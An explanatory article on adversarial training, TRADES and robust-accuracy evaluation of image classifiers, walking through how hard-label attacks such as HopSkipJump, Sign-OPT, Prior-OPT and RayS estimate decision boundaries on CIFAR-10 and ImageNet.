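# Testing adversarial training and TRADES with hard-label attacks: how the ranking of defences depends on the attack

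## What adversarial training and TRADES do, and what robust accuracy measures

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In image classification, the alteration is usually too small for a person to notice, so a classifier may label a photograph "truck" when it still looks like a cat to us. Adversarial training (AT) and TRADES are the two standard ways of training a neural network to resist such alterations. AT trains the network on altered images. TRADES is a variant that trains on clean images and adds a penalty when altering an image changes the network's prediction.

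Both methods make networks more robust, but Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, judge that people still withstand such alterations far better than neural networks do, despite some ten years of research. To compare defended models, researchers attack them and count the images that each one still classifies correctly. That count depends on the attack, so changing the attack sometimes changes which model ranks as more robust.

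### Norms, budgets and attackers

Much of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. A perturbation is a list of changes to those numbers, and a norm measures its size. The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute change to any single number. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

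The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest size that the attacker may use. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of robust models, fix it for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in L-infinity and at 0.5 in L2. (Image files store colour values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so some papers write the first budget as 8 and others as 0.031.)

The L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows all 3,072 numbers to shift by about 3% of their range. If they all shift that far, the perturbation has an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget of 0.5. The L2 budget, however, allows a single number to shift by half its range, about sixteen times the L-infinity limit. Robustness in one norm therefore need not carry over to the other. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) lists as one limit of adversarial training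 that training only on L-infinity examples gives limited protection under other measures of distance.

The norm and budget are part of a threat model, which specifies what an attacker wants, may do and knows. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues concede in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that norm-bounded perturbations match real threats poorly. They defend using them because a model that fails against these perturbations will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones too.

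What the attacker knows comes in three grades here:

- A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, that is, how the loss responds to a tiny change in each pixel value.
- A score-based attacker can only submit images, but reads back the class scores (0.7 for cat, 0.3 for dog) and can estimate a useful direction from the way they shift.
- A hard-label attacker reads back the word "cat" and nothing else. Most small changes to the image return the same word, so they give no hint of which direction is promising. Another name for this is a decision-based attack.

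For the second and third grades the query budget matters as well: how many times the attacker may ask the model about one image.

A white-box attacker can do anything a hard-label attacker can, because it can ignore the gradients. Carlini and colleagues therefore state in their guide that robustness against white-box attackers implies robustness against black-box ones, but not the reverse. This rule covers any attack an attacker could run, whereas an evaluation runs only particular attack programs. A gradient-based program can fail on an image where a program that uses only the model's predicted labels succeeds.

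### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on clean images small. The usual loss L is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the clean image x with the worst image inside the budget:

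$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Finding the inner maximum means attacking the current network, and the outer minimization trains the network against that attack. If the inner maximum were small for every image, no perturbation inside the budget could fool the model. The maximum is hard to find because a deep network's loss has many separate peaks as the perturbation varies. Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD).

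1. Start from a random point inside the budget around x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel value.
3. Keep only the sign of each gradient component, and move each pixel value by a fixed step α in that direction.
4. Project: pull any value that has moved more than ε from its original back to the edge of the allowed interval.
5. Repeat from the second step.

In one line, with Π for the projection onto the set S of allowed perturbations:

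$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y))\big)$$

On CIFAR-10 they trained with seven steps of size 2 and ε = 8, on the 0–255 scale. If a pixel with value 100 starts at 97 after the random draw and the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the first five steps raise it to 99, 101, 103, 105 and 107. The sixth would raise it to 109, but ε limits it to 108, where it stays. Training then updates the network's weights as usual, using the perturbed image in place of the clean one.

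The evidence that PGD gets close to the true maximum loss is experimental. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based method would find much higher maxima, but acknowledged that isolated ones might exist.

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. One CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports that the drop persists in newer models, with robust models scoring 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points lower on CIFAR-10 than ordinary models of matching architecture.

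### TRADES

This cost is the starting point of Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They split the robust error, the share of images that the attacker can get misclassified, into two parts. One is the natural error, the images that the model gets wrong with no attacker present. The other is the boundary error, the images that it gets right but that lie within ε of the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. TRADES gives each part its own term:

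$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathrm{CE}(f(x),y)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

CE is the cross-entropy on the clean image, and f(x) is the list of class probabilities. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_k p_k\ln(p_k/q_k)$, which is zero when two predictions p and q agree and grows as they move apart. The weight β, which the original paper writes as 1/λ, sets how heavily the loss penalises unstable predictions. Zhang and colleagues proved for two classes that smooth surrogates for the two errors give an upper bound on the robust error (strictly, on its excess over the lowest possible natural error). They used the same form for ten classes as a heuristic.

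The inner search is PGD again, but it maximises the KL term instead of the cross-entropy. TRADES starts the search from the clean image plus a little random noise, because at the clean image itself the divergence is at its minimum of zero, so the gradient is also zero and PGD would not move. The KL term doesn't use the correct label, so unlabelled images can help train the model.

Raising β increases robustness but lowers clean accuracy. On a ResNet-18, a mid-sized image network, Zhang and colleagues measured 91.31% clean accuracy and 26.53% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack at β = 0.1, compared with 81.72% and 50.64% at β = 5. Later work, such as *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021), often uses β = 6, one of the two values in Zhang and colleagues' main experiments.

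### The two losses on one image

Suppose the two classes are cat and dog, and the image shows a cat. The model gives the clean image a probability of 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog. Both inner searches return the same perturbed image, with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. The AT loss is −ln 0.4 = 0.92. For TRADES, the clean term is −ln 0.7 = 0.357 and the divergence is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.4) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.6) = 0.184. With β = 6, the TRADES loss is 0.357 + 6 × 0.184 = 1.46.

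The sizes 0.92 and 1.46 are not comparable with each other. What shapes the network is how each loss moves when the predictions move:

| Clean prediction | Perturbed prediction | AT loss | TRADES loss (β = 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.92 | 1.46 |
| (0.95, 0.05) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.92 | 4.24 |
| (0.4, 0.6) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| (0.95, 0.05) | (0.7, 0.3) | 0.36 | 1.25 |
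| (0.6, 0.4) | (0.55, 0.45) | 0.60 | 0.54 |

The first three rows have the same AT loss because that loss depends only on the probability the model gives the correct class on the worst image found, and ignores the clean prediction. The TRADES loss is low when the model classifies the clean image correctly and its prediction changes little under perturbation. In the third row, the model is equally wrong on the clean and perturbed images, so the stability penalty is zero.

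In the last two rows the model classifies both images correctly, but the two losses rank the rows differently. The AT loss is lower for the confident model, which drops from 0.95 to 0.7, while the TRADES loss is lower for the less confident model, which barely changes. Low confidence is common among robust networks. Salvatore and colleagues put it at 60–70% on correctly classified CIFAR-10 images, compared with 95% or more for many ordinary networks.

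Papers differ on the order of the two predictions inside the KL term. The survey *Adversarial Training* (2024) puts the perturbed prediction first, which would change the 1.46 to 1.51. Zhang and colleagues allow either order.

### Why every measured robust accuracy is an upper bound

The true robust accuracy of a model is the share of test images that it classifies correctly under every perturbation inside the budget. It does not depend on the attacker or on whether anyone has access to the model's weights. Computing it exactly is infeasible for networks of useful size; Croce and colleagues note that with norm-bounded perturbations the problem is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. Evaluators therefore run an attack and report the share of images that the model still classifies correctly.

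When an attack succeeds, anyone can check that the image it produced is within the budget and that the model misclassifies it. When an attack fails, either no adversarial example exists or the search missed it, and the result looks the same either way. Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs to show only one successful attack, while a defender has to show that none exists. The count of surviving images therefore includes every robust image plus any whose adversarial examples the attack missed, so it can overstate the number of robust images but never understate it. Certification methods prove a lower bound, but Croce and colleagues leave them out of the leaderboard because the bounds are often far below the real value.

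Measured robust accuracy depends on the attack. The same network from Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1% under the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Its true robust accuracy is at most 45.8%, and the other two figures are higher only because the weaker attacks missed some adversarial examples.

Some published figures cannot be a model's true robust accuracy. Mądry and colleagues cite an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy under FGSM at a budget of 0.7. An attacker who can change each pixel value by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same grey square, so no classifier could tell the images apart. FGSM accuracy can also overstate robustness at ordinary budgets when the training attack is too weak. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) studies catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained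 on one-step attacks starts to score higher under FGSM than on clean images while its accuracy under PGD falls to nearly 0%.

Attacks also miss adversarial examples because they optimise a surrogate loss, a smooth substitute for whether the model misclassifies an image. Suppose there are three classes and the first is correct. A perturbed image with probabilities (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) is classified correctly, with a cross-entropy of 0.92. Another with probabilities (0.45, 0.55, 0) is misclassified, although its cross-entropy is only 0.80. An attack that maximises cross-entropy selects the first image and fails. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives a theoretical argument that common attacks overstate robustness because of this mismatch.

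### How two upper bounds can reverse an order

A model's measured robust accuracy is M = R + g, where R is its true robust accuracy and g is the share of images for which an adversarial example exists but the attack missed it. If model A is truly more robust than model B, the measurement still ranks B first when B's g exceeds A's by more than the difference in R. Even a large g leaves the ranking unchanged if it is the same for every model, but an attack that works well on one model and badly on another can make the ranking wrong.

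*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) compares two CIFAR-10 defences under different attacks. PixelDefend, which cleans up each image with a generative model before classifying it, kept 75% accuracy against the strongest attack in its original evaluation. An adversarially trained network kept 47% against PGD. Under SPSA, a score-based attack that estimates slopes by comparing the model's outputs at nearby points, PixelDefend fell to about 10%. The adversarially trained network kept 51% under SPSA, so PGD's 47% remained the tighter upper bound on its robust accuracy. SPSA was much stronger than the earlier attack on PixelDefend but slightly weaker than PGD on the adversarially trained network, so the order of attacks by strength depends on the model.

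PixelDefend is an example of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients mislead an attack even though adversarial examples exist nearby. The cause can be a non-differentiable step, randomness or vanishing gradients. Masking makes adversarial examples harder to find using gradients, but, as Carlini and colleagues stress, it does not mean that there are fewer of them.

An order can flip without any masking. Zhang and colleagues trained TRADES with β = 1 and with β = 6 and attacked both models at the same L-infinity budget:

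| | β = 1 | β = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 88.64% | 84.92% |
| C&W attack | 84.03% | 81.24% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 49.14% | 56.61% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | 48.90% | 56.43% |

The model with β = 1 leads by almost three points under C&W, a white-box attack named after Carlini and Wagner, but the model with β = 6 leads by more than seven under PGD. The C&W run lowered each model's accuracy by fewer than five points, so its ranking is close to a ranking by clean accuracy. PGD found adversarial examples that the C&W run missed for at least 35% of the images on the β = 1 model and 25% on the β = 6 model. Both attacks give upper bounds on robust accuracy, but PGD's bounds are much tighter.

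An evaluator can tighten the bound on robust accuracy by running several attacks and counting an image as robust only if all of them fail. AutoAttack, the four-attack ensemble behind the RobustBench leaderboard, does this. Ten CIFAR-10 models that *Auto-ART* (2026) took from that leaderboard have robust accuracies from 43.21% to 70.69%. Each figure is the percentage of images that withstood the attacks tried so far.

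### Fixed budget and boundary distance

An image's boundary distance is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the model's predicted class. Robust accuracy at ε is the share of images that the model classifies correctly and whose boundary distance exceeds ε, which means that no perturbation up to ε changes the prediction. Robustness can also be measured by the mean boundary distance, which averages over all the images and does not require choosing ε.

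Robust accuracy and mean boundary distance can rank models differently even with perfect attacks. Suppose model A's decision boundary is 7/255 from every image, while model B's is 9/255 from half the images and 1/255 from the other half. At a budget of 8/255, B has the higher robust accuracy (50% against 0%), but A has the higher mean distance (7/255 against 5/255).

Researchers often report a distance for hard-label attacks, because these attacks can start from a heavily altered image that the model already misclassifies and work back towards the original. The average of these distances is called the average decision boundary distance (ADBD). Like robust accuracy, ADBD can overestimate a model's robustness, because a smaller perturbation than the one the attack found may also cross the boundary.

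TRADES won the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, in which the defending models returned only labels. The organisers attacked each model with the five best entries from the attack track and scored it by the mean L2 size of the smallest perturbation that fooled it. The TRADES entry beat the runner-up by 11.41%. The TRADES paper also reports robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 56.61% for TRADES and 47.04% for adversarial training, under a white-box attack with a fixed L-infinity budget. TRADES did well on both tests, but they differ in the attacker's access to the model, the norm and the measure, so neither result can substitute for the other.

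## How an attack works when it sees only the predicted label

PGD needs a gradient at every step, but a hard-label attacker has only the predicted label. The label is a step function of the image, constant except at the decision boundary, where it jumps. Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, point out that applying PGD or the C&W attack directly to labels would mean minimising such a function, which a gradient-based optimiser cannot do.

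Labels become informative at the decision boundary, where a small step in a random direction lands on the misclassified side about half the time. Each query there gives some information about the boundary's orientation. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) attributes the difficulty of this setting to the need to confine the search to a narrow region around the boundary.

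An attacker can reach the decision boundary with few queries. The attacker takes the original image and any misclassified image, queries the point halfway between them, and keeps the half whose ends have different labels. Repeating this step, called bisection, narrows the interval to about a thousandth of its length in ten queries. Finding where the boundary comes closest to the original image takes many more queries.

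*Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-Label Attacks with Transfer-Based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) sorts the attacks into two families. Boundary-search attacks keep a misclassified image and move it along the decision boundary towards the original. Ray-search attacks look for the direction from the original image in which the boundary is closest. Both try to minimise the distance between the original image and the misclassified one.

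Most of what follows is about untargeted attacks, which succeed if the model predicts any wrong label. Measuring robust accuracy requires this kind of attack. A targeted attack is harder because it has to produce one particular wrong label.

### Boundary Attack

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the first of these methods, Boundary Attack. It starts from a heavily perturbed image that the model already misclassifies. At each step, it draws a random change that brings the image closer to the original and queries the model with the result. If the model still misclassifies the image, the attack keeps the change; otherwise, it discards the change. The method was designed for the L2 norm.

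Boundary Attack needs no gradients, scores or training data, and Brendel and colleagues ran it against two commercial classifiers from Clarifai. It uses many queries, though, because each rejected step takes a query and yields no information the attack can use. Online services limit how fast a user may send images and may flag a long run of near-identical ones, so an attack that needs too many queries may be impractical.

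### HopSkipJump

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, found a use for the rejected steps. If a small step from the boundary leads back to the correct label, then the opposite step probably leads to a wrong one. Averaging many such results gives an estimate of the direction that leads most directly into the misclassified region. Their attack, HopSkipJump or HSJA, runs as follows, with x for the original image:

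1. Blend x with random noise, and increase the share of noise until the model misclassifies the blend.
2. Bisect between this image and x. Stop close to the boundary, on the misclassified side, and call the point x_t.
3. Draw B random directions u of length 1, and query the model at x_t + ρu for each, where ρ is a very small distance. Write φ = +1 if the model misclassifies the point and φ = −1 if it doesn't.
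4. Combine the answers into one direction, where $\bar\phi$ is the average of the B values of φ:

$$v=\frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\big(\phi(x_t+\rho u_b)-\bar\phi\big)\,u_b$$

5. Move from x_t along v. In round t, try a step as long as the current distance to x divided by √t, and halve it until the model misclassifies the new point.
6. Return to the second step with the new point.

An example with two pixels shows why the fourth step works. Let the boundary be a vertical line with the misclassified region on its right, so that the correct direction is (1, 0). The attacker draws (0.6, 0.8), (0.8, −0.6), (−0.28, 0.96) and (−0.96, −0.28). The first two point right and get +1, while the others point left and get −1, which reverses them. When the attacker adds the four vectors, the components across the boundary add up and the components along it mostly cancel. The sum is (2.64, −0.48), about 10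 degrees from the correct direction.

Subtracting $\bar\phi$ corrects for a small bias. Bisection stops slightly inside the misclassified region, so more than half of the samples usually get the value +1. If 70 of 100 do, the average is 0.4 and the weights become 0.6 and −1.4, which gives each of the rarer −1 values more influence.

HSJA uses most of its queries on the random directions, which take 100√t queries in round t. On a CIFAR-10 image, bisection to the published precision takes another 18 queries per round in the L2 version and 24 in the L-infinity version. A budget of 1,000 queries is therefore enough for only about five rounds, and 10,000 is enough for roughly 25.

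The L-infinity version changes two steps. It moves every pixel value by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of the matching component of v, as PGD does with the gradient. To return to the boundary, it clips each pixel value to a shrinking interval around its original value instead of moving the image along a straight line.

Chen and colleagues proved that if the model had two classes and the L2 version used the true gradient, the attack would converge to a point where the line back to the original input meets the boundary at a right angle. The nearest boundary point has this property, but more distant points can have it too, so the attack may settle on a perturbation larger than necessary.

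In tests on an undefended CIFAR-10 network, HSJA reached a median L2 distance of 0.56 after 1,000 queries, compared with 2.78 for Boundary Attack. After 20,000 queries, the distances were 0.13 for HSJA and 0.27 for Boundary Attack. A large distance after 1,000 queries of Boundary Attack may therefore reflect an unfinished search rather than a distant decision boundary.

### GeoDA

GeoDA also estimates the boundary's normal, the direction perpendicular to it. According to *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Khine, Li and colleagues, 2026), GeoDA's central assumption is that the boundary is nearly flat close to the image.

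On a flat boundary, the normal and one boundary point b are enough to compute the nearest boundary point exactly. If w is the normal with length 1, the nearest point in L2 is

$$x+\big((b-x)\cdot w\big)\,w$$

The attacker can then spend nearly all the queries on estimating w. To reach the nearest point in L-infinity, the attacker instead moves every pixel value by the same amount, in the direction given by the sign of its component in w.

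GeoDA treats the decision boundary as locally flat, but Khine and colleagues argue that deep networks have narrow regions of sharp curvature where this approximation fails. They build instead on CGBA, which searches along a semicircle and so meets the boundary however it curves. GeoDA's performance therefore depends partly on the shape of a model's boundary, which a defence may change.

### From a step function to a distance

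A ray search begins with a different question: how far must the attacker go in a given direction before the label changes? For a direction θ (here a list of pixel changes, not the network's weights), this distance is

$$g(\theta)=\min\Big\{\lambda>0:\; c\Big(x+\lambda\frac{\theta}{\|\theta\|}\Big)\neq y\Big\}$$

where c is the predicted class and y the correct one. Unlike the label, g usually changes smoothly as the direction turns. The attacker can measure it by bisection and then look for the direction that makes it smallest.

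OPT, the attack that Cheng and colleagues built on this idea, estimates the slope of g by finite differences. It measures g(θ), turns the direction slightly by adding a small random vector σu, measures g again, and divides the change in g by σ. The method also works on models without gradients, so they used it on gradient-boosted decision trees too.

However, each measurement of g requires a full bisection. If a bisection takes 20 queries, measuring the slope along 200 random vectors takes 4,000. A bisection can also miss the nearest crossing when a ray leaves the correct region, re-enters it and leaves again, so OPT needs a finer search along the ray when it is not already close to the boundary.

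### Sign-OPT: one query for one slope

Cheng, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Sign-OPT*, observed that the attacker doesn't need the size of each slope. It is enough to know whether turning towards u brings the boundary closer, and one query settles that. The attacker already knows the distance g(θ) along the current direction. So the attacker goes exactly that far along the turned direction and reads the label:

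$$\mathrm{sign}\big(g(\theta+\sigma u)-g(\theta)\big)=\begin{cases}+1 & \text{if } c\Big(x+g(\theta)\dfrac{\theta+\sigma u}{\|\theta+\sigma u\|}\Big)=y\\[2mm]-1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If the label is wrong, the turned ray has already crossed the boundary, so the boundary is closer in that direction. If the label is still correct, the boundary is farther away. (The wrong label is the more reliable answer. A correct label could also mean that the ray has crossed the boundary twice, though this is unlikely for a very small turn.)

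In an example that again uses two pixels, the original is at (0, 0) and the model misclassifies every point whose first coordinate exceeds 1. The current direction, (0.8, 0.6), meets the boundary at a distance of 1.25 from the original.

- Adding 0.1 to the first component gives (0.9, 0.6). At distance 1.25 this ray reaches a first coordinate of 1.04. The label is wrong, so the sign is −1. The full distance, which the attacker never measures, is 1.20.
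- Adding 0.1 to the second component gives (0.8, 0.7). At distance 1.25 this ray reaches only 0.94. The label is correct, so the sign is +1. The full distance is 1.33.

The estimated gradient is (−1, 1). Moving against it increases the first component and reduces the second, which turns the ray towards the nearest boundary point at (1, 0). The estimate took two queries, which showed the attacker the signs of the two changes but not their sizes, −0.05 and +0.08.

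The whole attack repeats this in thousands of dimensions:

1. Try 100 random directions, measure g for each, and start from the best.
2. Draw q random vectors u and find the sign for each with one query. Cheng and colleagues use q = 200.
3. Multiply each u by its sign and average the results. This average is the estimated gradient of g.
4. Move θ against the estimate, choosing the length of the step by a short line search.
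5. Measure g(θ) again by bisection, and return to the second step.

In the Sign-OPT paper, Cheng and colleagues tested 100 images per setting on undefended networks. After 4,000 queries per image on CIFAR-10, the average L2 distance was 0.26 for Sign-OPT, 0.77 for OPT and 3.12 for Boundary Attack. They found that Sign-OPT performed about as well as HSJA, which progressed faster at first but sometimes ended with a larger perturbation.

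At an L2 budget of 0.5, Sign-OPT with 12,000 queries succeeded on 95% of the CIFAR-10 images, compared with 85% for the white-box C&W attack. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, C&W did better, with 99% against 94% at a budget of 1.5. The CIFAR-10 result shows that a label-only attack can find adversarial examples that a gradient-based attack misses, even on a network that nobody designed to mislead gradients. It doesn't show that labels are more useful than gradients, since a stronger white-box attack could have closed the gap.

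### How accurate the estimated direction is

Two hundred signs are few for an image with 3,072 values. Ma and colleagues worked out how closely the Sign-OPT estimate matches the true gradient of g. Their measure is the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For q random vectors in d dimensions, the expected cosine is

$$\mathbb{E}[\cos]=\sqrt{q}\;\frac{\Gamma(d/2)}{\sqrt{\pi}\,\Gamma\big((d+1)/2\big)}\;\approx\;\sqrt{\frac{2q}{\pi d}}$$

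Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The exact form applies to a variant of Sign-OPT whose random vectors are all at right angles to each other. In so many dimensions, ordinary random vectors are also nearly at right angles, as long as q is much smaller than d.

The estimate is a sum of q unit vectors at right angles to each other, so its length is √q. Each vector has the correct sign, so it adds a positive amount to the estimate's inner product with the true gradient's direction. On average that amount is about √(2/(πd)), the typical size of one coordinate of a random unit vector. Adding q of these amounts and dividing by the length √q gives the approximate form, √(2q/(πd)).

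With q = 200, the cosine is about 0.20 on CIFAR-10, an angle of 78 degrees. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. At 224 by 224 pixels, each image has 150,528 values, and the cosine falls to about 0.03. The angle is then 88 degrees, so the estimate is almost at right angles to the direction the attacker wants. The attack still makes progress because it takes many steps, each slightly better than random.

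ImageNet images have 49 times as many values as CIFAR-10 images, so matching the CIFAR-10 cosine would take 49 times as many queries per step, or 9,800.

This inaccuracy comes mainly from the small number of directions tried, and little of it comes from reducing each slope to a sign. If the attacker knew the exact slope along all 200 vectors, the best possible estimate would have a cosine of about √(q/d), or 0.26 on CIFAR-10. Using only the signs gives about 80% of that. If the attacker used the same 200 queries to measure exact slopes, at 20 queries each, they would cover only ten vectors, and the cosine would be about 0.06.

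The same reasoning applies to HSJA, which also sums random directions weighted by signs. On a flat boundary, its first batch of 100 directions gives a cosine of about 0.14 on CIFAR-10.

### Prior-OPT: directions from surrogate models

An attacker who can try only a limited number of directions can choose better ones. The attacker may have another network trained for a similar task, called a surrogate, and can compute its gradients without querying the target. If the two networks have similar decision boundaries, the surrogate's gradient is a better direction to try than a random vector. Ma and colleagues call such a direction a prior and base their attack, Prior-OPT, on it.

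To obtain the prior, the attacker follows the current direction θ until the surrogate's label changes, then computes the gradient of a margin at that point. The margin is the surrogate's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. Ma and colleagues prove that this gradient is proportional to the gradient of the surrogate's own g, which the attacker could not differentiate directly because g is computed by bisection.

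The simplest way to combine the prior with the random vectors is Prior-Sign-OPT, which makes all the vectors perpendicular to each other and then uses one query per vector to choose its sign. This gives a good prior no more weight than any random vector. Even if the prior matches the true gradient perfectly, the other 199 vectors only add noise, and the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is 1/√200, or about 0.07. That is worse than the 0.20 that Sign-OPT reaches with no prior.

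Prior-OPT avoids this by spending more queries where they matter:

1. Query each random vector once for its sign, and add the signed vectors into a single direction.
2. Measure the actual slope of g along that combined direction, using bisection.
3. Measure the actual slope along each prior in the same way.
4. Weight each direction by its measured slope and add them up.

With one surrogate, this takes only two slope measurements beyond the single queries. A useful prior has a steep slope and receives a large weight, while a useless one has a slope near zero and receives almost no weight.

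The formulas in the paper allow a comparison. Suppose the prior has a cosine of 0.3 with the true gradient, and q = 200:

| Expected cosine with the true gradient | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, 224 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT, no prior | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Prior-Sign-OPT | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Prior-OPT | 0.36 | 0.30 |

The gain is largest on ImageNet, because the quality of the prior does not fall as the number of pixels grows.

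A real surrogate helps more when it closely resembles the target. On ResNet-101, a common convolutional network, one surrogate reduced the mean L2 distance after 10,000 queries from 4.75 to 2.16. On a vision transformer (ViT), which has a quite different architecture, a ResNet-50 surrogate gave a distance of 5.20, worse than the 4.57 Sign-OPT achieved without a surrogate. Adding ConViT, also a transformer, as a second surrogate reduced the distance to 3.61.

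Ma and colleagues used adversarially trained surrogates to attack defended networks. These surrogates give the attacker more information than the labels alone, so *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) leaves Prior-OPT out of its comparison of label-only attacks.

### RayS: a search without gradients

*RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) is an L-infinity attack that drops gradient estimation. Earlier work had found that successful PGD perturbations mostly lie at the corners of the allowed region, where every pixel value changes by the full ε, either up or down. RayS therefore searches only directions made of +1s and −1s.

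For a flat boundary this restriction loses nothing, since the nearest point in L-infinity always lies in such a direction. For a curved boundary it may exclude the best perturbation. It still leaves 2^3072 directions for a CIFAR-10 image, far too many to try one by one, so RayS improves a single direction step by step:

1. Start with +1 for every pixel value, and set the best radius found so far to infinity.
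2. Flip the signs in one block of the direction.
3. Fast check: query the image at the best radius along the new direction. If the label is still correct, this direction cannot improve on the best radius (unless the ray crosses the boundary twice), so discard it.
4. If the label is wrong, bisect between zero and the best radius to find where the label changes. Keep the new direction if its radius is smaller.
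5. Go on to the next block. After the last one, cut the direction into twice as many blocks and start again.

The bisection checks the label at the midpoint of the interval. If the label is correct, the boundary lies farther out, so the lower end of the interval moves up to the midpoint. If it is wrong, the boundary lies closer, so the upper end moves down to the midpoint. The paper's listing swaps these two updates. On a ray that crosses the boundary once, a search that followed the listing literally would end either near zero or back at the old radius.

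A direction with four pixel values is enough to follow the search. Let the model misclassify the image when 3δ₁ − 2δ₂ + 4δ₃ + δ₄ reaches 0.6, where the δs are the changes to the four values. For the direction (1, 1, 1, 1) the coefficients add up to 6, so the radius is 0.1. Now flip one sign at a time:

| Direction tried | Sum of signed coefficients | Value at the best radius | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
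| (−1, 1, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 × 0.1 = 0 | discard |
| (1, −1, 1, 1) | 10 | 10 × 0.1 = 1.0 | bisect; new radius 0.06 |
| (1, −1, −1, 1) | 2 | 2 × 0.06 = 0.12 | discard |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 8 | 8 × 0.06 = 0.48 | discard |

Three of the four attempts took one query each. The other needed a bisection, which tested 0.05, where the label was correct, then 0.075, where it was wrong, and converged to 0.06. The final direction has the same signs as the coefficients, and no smaller L-infinity perturbation reaches this boundary.

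The fast check is the same query that Sign-OPT uses to find a sign. Sign-OPT averages 200 of the answers into an estimate before it moves, whereas RayS acts on each answer immediately and runs a bisection only when the check has shown that the radius will shrink.

Flipping whole blocks also saves queries, because neighbouring pixels often need to change in the same direction. RayS starts with the whole image as one block, then divides it into 2 blocks, then 4, then 8, and so on. On CIFAR-10, the first eight stages try 255 flips, and each block in the eighth stage contains 24 values. Yuan and colleagues restate this loop with a corrected block counter, because the printed counter is also wrong.

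Chen and Gu prove that, with enough queries, RayS reaches a direction that no single sign flip can improve, though flipping two signs together might still shorten the radius. Because RayS finds a radius for almost any image, whether or not that radius falls within ε, they also introduce ADBD to report it.

RayS is designed only for untargeted L-infinity attacks, but Yuan and colleagues also tried it as a targeted attack. Within 5,000 queries, it succeeded on 38.9% of CIFAR-10 images at a budget of 0.03 and on none of 1,000 ImageNet images at 0.2. RayS starts its search along a ray of +1s, which rarely leads to one chosen class out of a thousand. Their own attack, GuidedRay, runs the same search but takes its starting signs from the difference between the original image and an image of the target class. It succeeded on 81.0% of the CIFAR-10 images and 40.2% of the ImageNet images.

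### Norms and query budgets

Boundary Attack, OPT and Sign-OPT were designed for L2, although OPT and Sign-OPT have L-infinity extensions. HSJA has a version for each norm. Ma and colleagues provide Prior-OPT for both norms but report most results in L2, and they also ran GeoDA in L2. Chen and Gu argue that none of the earlier attacks, including HSJA, had been properly optimised for L-infinity.

They tested this on undefended networks, with 1,000 correctly classified images per network and at most 10,000 queries per image. The table gives the share of images on which each attack succeeded in L-infinity:

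| Attack | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.031 | ImageNet (ResNet-50), ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| OPT | 31.0% | 14.2% |
| Sign-OPT | 60.1% | 36.0% |
| HSJA | 99.7% | 19.9% |
| RayS | 99.8% | 99.8% |

White-box PGD succeeded on every image in both columns, so every failure here means that an attack missed an adversarial example that exists. Sign-OPT, which beat C&W in L2 on a similar CIFAR-10 network, missed 40% of the images in L-infinity. HSJA was almost perfect on CIFAR-10 but fell behind Sign-OPT on ImageNet. Testing the ImageNet network only with HSJA would have given a robust accuracy of about 80% on these images, when the true figure was zero.

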